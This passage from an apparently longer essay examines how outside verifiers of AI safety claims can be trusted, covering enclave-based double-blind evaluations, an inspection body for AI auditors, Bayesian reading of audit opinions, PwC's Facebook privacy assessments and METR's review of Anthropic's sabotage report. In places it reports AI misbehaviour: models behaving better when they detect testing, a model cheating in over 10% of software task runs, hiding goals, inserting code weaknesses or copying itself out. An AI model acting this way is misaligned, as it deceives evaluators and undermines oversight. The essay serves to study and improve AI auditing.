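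Either side may also want to hide some of its code. The enclave can then restrict the hidden parts to a list of approved operations, none of which can send data out. For example, the developer can't see the evaluator's scoring method but knows the method can't copy the model.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first such tests of a company's confidential model. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own questions, meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

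According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and Google could not see the questions or answers. OpenMined, which developed the software, had tried an earlier version with Anthropic and the UK's institute in 2024. That trial used an old public model, GPT-2, and five rows of a biology dataset, so neither side had a real secret to protect.

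The pilots address the problem of leaked test data. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. A model trained on the questions can score well without the ability the test should measure. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares this to a student seeing the exam paper in advance. The protection adds less than 5% to the computing cost. But Flash-Lite is a small model from 2025, so calling it "frontier-class" is generous. The published accounts also come from organisations that took part.

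The security still depends on trusting the companies involved. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that a cloud company and a chip manufacturer could defeat the protection by working together, and that outsiders cannot inspect some of the chip's lowest-level software. The protection is therefore strong only for someone who believes the two companies have too little reason to collude. That is harder to believe for the pilots, which tested Google's model on Google's cloud. Google would still have needed the chip manufacturer's help or an undiscovered flaw to defeat the protection, but using another company's cloud would have been more convincing.

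Somebody also has to check the software and hardware for flaws, and these reviews often have gaps. NCC Group spent 100 person-days reviewing Private AI Compute but did not cover the confidential computing platform underneath it.

Even perfect security would not show that the test was valid. The questions may not measure real danger well, and a model that detects it is being tested may behave unusually well. If the evaluator gets only overall scores, it may also overlook a scoring error like the one that missed 8 of Larkfield's 28 successes. Someone would have to read the answers to catch such an error, so the enclave should save an encrypted copy of them for a second verifier before it shuts down.

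The enclave also can't verify that the developer supplied the right model. It would have run Larkfield's weakened copy and certified the result. One remedy is to compare the fingerprint of the tested model with that of the model customers use. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs models for customers in protected hardware, with a public policy listing the approved versions of the model, its software and its instructions. If Larkfield served its customers this way, the insurer could check for itself that Ostrey had tested the version they use.

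Developers can also publish only the best of several honest results. Trask and colleagues mention a leading laboratory that tried 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking site and published the best score. An enclave would certify each of the 27 scores, so readers would also need a public record of every test started to see that the published score had been selected.

### An auditor of AI auditors

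Brundage and colleagues propose a body like the PCAOB for AI. It would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. They hope a body outside government could keep up with the industry.

Finding people to run the inspection body would be difficult, because most people who know enough work for developers or verifiers. The proposal's contributors, who did not necessarily endorse every claim in it, include staff of METR, Apollo, Transluce and AVERI, all of which the body might have to inspect. Verifiers should advise on the standards, but most of the board should come from elsewhere. A compulsory levy on developers could fund the body, so that no company could reduce its payment after an unwelcome inspection.

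*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) proposes that national authorities, such as specialised AI safety institutes, accredit outside evaluators. This would be quicker because some of these institutes already have technical staff and experience with confidential models. But several also test models themselves, so they would be judging organisations they work with or compete against. A separate inspection team would reduce this conflict of interest.

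The body, whoever ran it, could examine a verifier's contracts, finances, early drafts and notes. It could check whether the verifier did the work it described, left out contrary evidence or changed a grade after the developer complained. It could also repeat a sample of the tests. It would be much less able to settle whether a catastrophe is as unlikely as the verifier believes, but it could judge whether the evidence in the file supports that belief.

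A financial auditor keeps its own working papers, but METR's staff at Anthropic use the company's hardware, so much of their evidence may stay on Anthropic's systems. An inspector who visited only METR might find little to read. The inspecting body would therefore need a legal right to see the developer's records as well as the verifier's. The White House accord does not create that right, and a developer could refuse a voluntary request when an inspection mattered most.

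The inspections need not require many staff at first. If verifiers published 20 opinions a year, the body inspected one in five, and each inspection took 100 person-days, the work would occupy about two full-time inspectors. Punishing a bad verifier would be harder because so few are qualified. Disqualifying one might leave developers with nobody suitable to hire, so the body would also need milder penalties, such as fines or a compulsory second review of the verifier's next few opinions.

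Brundage and colleagues also suggest a step that needs no new law. AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers could pay for independent studies of how good the audits are and publish the results. The people doing these studies could see confidential evidence only if the original contracts allowed it, so verifiers should start adding a clause such as this one:

> The verifier will publish its opinion with a fingerprint of its full file and keep the file for five years. A reviewer chosen by neither party may read the file and the developer's underlying records, on the developer's premises if necessary, and may repeat any test. The reviewer will protect confidential details but may publish whether it agrees with the opinion.

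## Working out how much a published opinion should change a reader's mind

The insurer has some doubt about Larkfield's claim before it reads Ostrey's opinion. The less often Ostrey would approve a wrong claim, the more a clean opinion should reduce that doubt. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, combines the insurer's initial doubt with its estimate of how often Ostrey would make that mistake to calculate how much doubt should remain.

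### A calculation with 1,000 claims

Suppose the insurer thinks there is a 20% chance that a claim like Larkfield's is materially wrong. It also thinks that a typical verifier gives a clean opinion to 95% of sound claims and 40% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 such claims, it should expect:

| | Clean opinion | Modified opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 800 sound claims | 760 | 40 |
| 200 wrong claims | 80 | 120 |

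Of the 840 claims with a clean opinion, 80 are wrong, so a clean opinion lowers the chance of a wrong claim from 20% to about 9.5%. Of the 160 with a modified opinion, 120 are wrong, so a modified opinion raises the chance to 75%. As a formula:

> chance that a claim is wrong after a clean opinion = (wrong claims that pass) / (wrong claims that pass + sound claims that pass)

If a stricter verifier passed only 10% of wrong claims, a clean opinion would lower the chance that the claim is wrong to about 2.6%, and a modified opinion would raise it to about 82%.

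The modified opinion changes the insurer's mind much more than the clean one because this verifier rarely objects to a sound claim. If it objected to 20% of sound claims instead of 5%, a modified opinion would raise the chance that the claim is unsound to only 43%, while a clean opinion would still lower it to about 11%. Verifiers who add a reservation to every report to protect themselves make their warnings less useful without making their approvals much more reassuring.

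A reader's remaining doubt also depends on their initial doubt. After a clean opinion from the weaker verifier, a reader who started with a 50% chance that the claim was wrong should still put that chance at about 30%, while one who started at 5% should put it at about 2%.

The hardest number to find is the share of wrong claims that pass. The level of assurance gives only a rough idea of it, since a verifier who does more work should miss less. The pollution audits in Gujarat show how high that share can be. Auditors reported 7% of plants over the particulate limit when the true figure was about 59%, so at least 52 of every 93 plants they passed should have failed. A clean report lowered the chance that a plant was over the limit from about 59% to 56% at best.

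For narrow claims about AI, a regulator could measure the share of flawed reports a verifier passes by planting errors in practice cases. If the verifier passed 4 of 10 flawed reports, the best estimate would be 40%, with a 95% interval from about 12% to 74%. The insurer's 9.5% could then be anything from 3% to 16%. Ten cases would still be enough to expose a verifier that passes everything.

The calculation also rests on several assumptions:

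- The opinion covers the claim the reader cares about.
- The reader's starting doubt does not already take account of the same evidence.
- The pass rates apply to this developer as well as to an average one.
- The opinion would have appeared whatever its conclusion.

### When the developer can try two verifiers

Suppose Larkfield can hire two of the weaker verifiers and publish any clean opinion it gets. If their errors are independent, 64% of wrong claims and nearly all sound claims will get a clean opinion from at least one of them. If the insurer knows Larkfield could have done this, a clean opinion should lower its doubt only to about 13.8%. With five verifiers, the figure is 18.7%, so the insurer learns almost nothing from the published opinion.

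Two verifiers are unlikely to make fully independent errors. They may have similar training, read the same logs or test the same weakened copy of the model. In this table, a correlation of 0 means that their errors on each kind of claim are independent, and 1 means that they always reach the same conclusion:

| Correlation | Chance the claim is wrong if Larkfield publishes one clean opinion and could have hidden another | Chance the claim is wrong if both opinions are public and clean |
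|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.8% | 4.2% |
| 0.5 | 11.8% | 7.0% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 9.5% |

When verifiers tend to make the same errors, a developer like Larkfield gains less from shopping around, because a second verifier is more likely to repeat the first one's conclusion. For the same reason, two public opinions are less reassuring than they seem. An insurer that sees two clean opinions should ask what the second verifier did differently before treating them as separate evidence.

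### What silence means

Sometimes the insurer finds no opinion. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out an argument for assuming the worst in such cases. Suppose verifiers have privately scored ten developers from 1 to 10, with a different score for each. If nobody publishes, customers assume that each developer has the average score, 5.5. Developers that scored 6 or more therefore gain by publishing. Customers then know that the silent ones scored 5 or less, with an average of 3, so those that scored 4 or 5 publish as well. This continues until only the developer that scored 1 has nothing to gain from publishing, and customers can infer its score from its silence.

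The argument works only if customers know that every developer has a score. If some developers never hired a verifier, one with a terrible score can pretend to be among them. The effect is large even with the single weaker verifier from the first calculation. Suppose developers publish every clean opinion and hide every modified one, and that those with sound and wrong claims are equally likely to commission a review:

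| Share of developers that commissioned a review | Chance the claim is wrong if no opinion appears |
|---|---|
| All, and outsiders know it | 75% |
| Half, but outsiders don't know which | 28% |
| One in ten, but outsiders don't know which | 21% |

In the last case, the insurer has hardly any more reason to worry than before. Ostrey's improved contract allows a notice that an engagement has started, which would move Larkfield from the bottom of this table to the top. Once the review was too late for ordinary delays to explain, silence would be almost as informative as a modified opinion.

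Redactions are harder to interpret because publishing evidence can reveal trade secrets. A developer has the same reason to redact evidence containing a trade secret whether that evidence is reassuring or worrying, so readers can infer little from a redaction without the verifier's redaction statement.

### PwC's clean opinions on Facebook

After an investigation, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered Facebook in 2012 to run a comprehensive privacy programme and obtain regular assessments from an independent professional. Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) to do the assessments.

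PwC (2013) concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness" during the 180 days to February 11, 2013. It gave the same opinion on the two years to February 11, 2017, even though Facebook already knew that the political data firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data (Ortutay, 2018, *Audit clears Facebook despite Cambridge Analytica leaks*). Facebook had learned of the leak in late 2015, according to MIT Technology Review's *A 2017 audit said Facebook’s data practices were A-OK*. The leak affected up to 87 million people. It is unclear whether Facebook told PwC about it.

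A reader who treated these two clean opinions as if they were independent opinions from our weaker verifier would have lowered their doubt from 20% to about 4%. That would have been a mistake because the assessments had a narrow scope, they relied on what Facebook's managers told PwC, and the public could not see most of the evidence.

PwC (2017) excluded Facebook-owned affiliates that operated independently from its scope. This exclusion doesn't explain the failure, because Cambridge Analytica's data came from Facebook's own platform, through an app that a Cambridge University researcher had offered to users.

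What counted as a privacy control mattered more. Facebook (2015) described its programme to the FTC as nine assertions supported by 61 controls. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019), the controls did not include screening app developers before giving them access to user data. Developers ticked a box to accept Facebook's policies, which forbade them to pass the data to data brokers. Facebook then relied on penalising violations it learned of after the developers had the data. Every control could therefore have worked as Facebook described while a developer sold the data it had collected.

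Facebook also had a large say in the criteria. PwC's *Report of Independent Accountants* (2015) states that PwC judged the programme on "Company-specific criteria". MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* adds that a company could change the standard between assessments, and that Facebook had done so. Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, quotes a security expert who compares this kind of certification to a high jump in which the athlete designs the bar. Facebook claimed to use the accounting profession's existing, detailed privacy principles as a benchmark, but Gray found little sign of them in the assertions that PwC assessed.

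PwC's reliance on Facebook's managers is a different problem, because even good criteria don't help if the verifier never hears about a violation. The Department of Justice alleged that Facebook considered a developer's financial value to the company when deciding how severely and how quickly to punish the developer, and that Facebook never told PwC this. A verifier could check for this by comparing the penalties in a random sample of violations, but readers of the public reports can't tell whether PwC did.

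Much of the communication between the FTC and PwC also went through Facebook. In 2015 the FTC asked for PwC to verify in detail how its assessment had covered the companies Facebook had bought. PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, which it called "our client", and Facebook forwarded it with a longer letter of its own. PwC wrote that it had read Facebook's letter and that the letter matched its own understanding, and offered to speak to the FTC directly. When the FTC asked a similar question in 2017, Facebook again wrote the detailed answer, and PwC confirmed in a few sentences that the description was consistent with its report.

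PwC tested Facebook's controls and found at least one real weakness, so its work was not as circular as Gray's criticism of such assessments implies. Gray calls them circular because the assessor certifies a programme as reasonable on the basis of the managers' assertion that it is.

In its 2013 report, PwC found "limited evidence" that Facebook had checked whether phone makers followed its data policies, but the public did not learn of this until five years later. Engadget's *Facebook didn't check how phone makers handled the user data it shared* (2018) explains that PwC had tested Facebook's partnerships with Microsoft and the maker of the BlackBerry. According to TheWrap's *Facebook Failed to Monitor How Device Makers Accessed User Data*, the finding was missing from the version of the report the FTC released in June 2018. It became public that autumn only because Facebook had described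 it in a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, who shared the letter with reporters. Facebook called the finding an "exception" to a positive assessment and said it had since addressed the issues.

Facebook had earlier said that the redacted portion contained trade secrets and did not alter the auditor's findings, according to IAPP's *Will public release of privacy audits be the wave of the future*. This was true in a narrow sense, because PwC's overall opinion was clean with or without the missing passage. But a reader would have wanted to know about the weakness, and the assurance about the redactions came from Facebook, not PwC.

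Secrecy still explains only part of the failure. Facebook (2013) sent the FTC both a confidential version and a redacted one, so the regulator saw more than the public did. The missing passage also concerned phone makers, so publishing it would not have exposed Cambridge Analytica, but it might have led an outside expert to ask whether Facebook monitored app developers any better.

The three problems affect the calculation differently. If PwC's tests could not have detected misuse by app developers, it would have passed Facebook equally often with or without the misuse, and a reader worried about apps should have kept their doubt at 20%. Reliance on managers makes a verifier more likely to pass a wrong claim when the managers hide something. If this reliance raised the pass rate for wrong claims from 40% to 80%, a clean opinion would lower the reader's doubt only from 20% to about 17%. Hiding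 the evidence doesn't change the pass rates behind a finished opinion, but it prevents readers from estimating those rates and noticing the other two problems.

A later order provides a rough test of which problem mattered most. It required the assessor to gather facts, sample and test for itself, and according to the FTC, the assessor must not rely primarily on what Facebook's managers assert. Protiviti, a consulting firm, made the first assessment under this order in 2021 and reported gaps and weaknesses in the programme. MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses* quotes its conclusion that "substantial additional work is required".

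Facebook and the FTC heavily redacted the summary before releasing it, yet readers learned more from it than from PwC's clean opinions. This suggests that changing what the assessor did was more valuable than publishing more of the evidence. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the assessor, the order and the privacy programme all changed at about the same time.

### A checklist for readers

The order of these questions matters because a bad answer to an early one can make the later ones irrelevant. For example, if an opinion covers the wrong claim, it doesn't matter how carefully the verifier checked it. The answers here are for METR's March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6.

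1. **Does the opinion cover the claim the reader cares about?** The report covers eight ways in which the model's own actions could contribute to a catastrophe, such as inserting hidden weaknesses into code or copying itself out of the company. An insurer worried about criminals misusing the model should learn almost nothing from METR's agreement.

2. **Who chose the criteria, and could the claim have failed them?** Anthropic chose the eight pathways, and METR agreed that low risk on all of them would mean low risk overall. But METR noted that Anthropic never specified how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count as evidence of dangerous goals. Without such a limit, it is hard to tell what result would have changed Anthropic's conclusion.

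3. **What did the verifier check for itself?** METR had its own measurements of the model's abilities, though it had not collected them for this review. In one set of long software tasks, the model cheated in more than 10% of runs. For much of the rest, METR relied on Anthropic's report, its answers to questions and a draft review by Anthropic's own staff.

4. **Did the hidden evidence matter, and who says so?** METR itself judged that the redactions mattered little, which is much better than Facebook's assurance about its own redactions.

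5. **Would readers have found out about a bad opinion?** Probably, because METR could announce the review in advance, although Anthropic had a veto.

6. **Which parts did the verifier doubt?** METR agreed with the main conclusion. It only "mostly" agreed about three of the eight pathways, because Anthropic's case for them relied on tests of the model's goals that METR thought were not sensitive enough. It was uncertain whether those tests would catch a model that was hiding its goals.

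7. **Is the opinion still current?** METR reviewed a version of the report from March 3, 2026. A reader using a newer model needs a newer opinion.

The reader can then put rough numbers on the answers. Nobody can measure how often METR would agree with a wrong claim about catastrophe, and its reputation helps little in estimating this. METR's own tests are a reason to guess low, but it also has doubts about hidden goals, which are a reason to guess higher. Suppose METR would agree with 95% of sound claims and somewhere between 30% and 70% of wrong ones. A reader who saw a 20% chance that the main conclusion was wrong should then lower that to between 7% and 16% after learning that METR agrees.

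The same review should make a reader more doubtful about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide its goals. Suppose METR would answer "uncertain" for 20% of sound claims and 50% of wrong ones. A reader who began by giving this claim a 20% chance of being wrong should raise that to about 38% after seeing that answer. A company that depends on Anthropic's tests to catch hidden goals therefore has more reason to worry after reading the review, even though the headline is that METR agreed.
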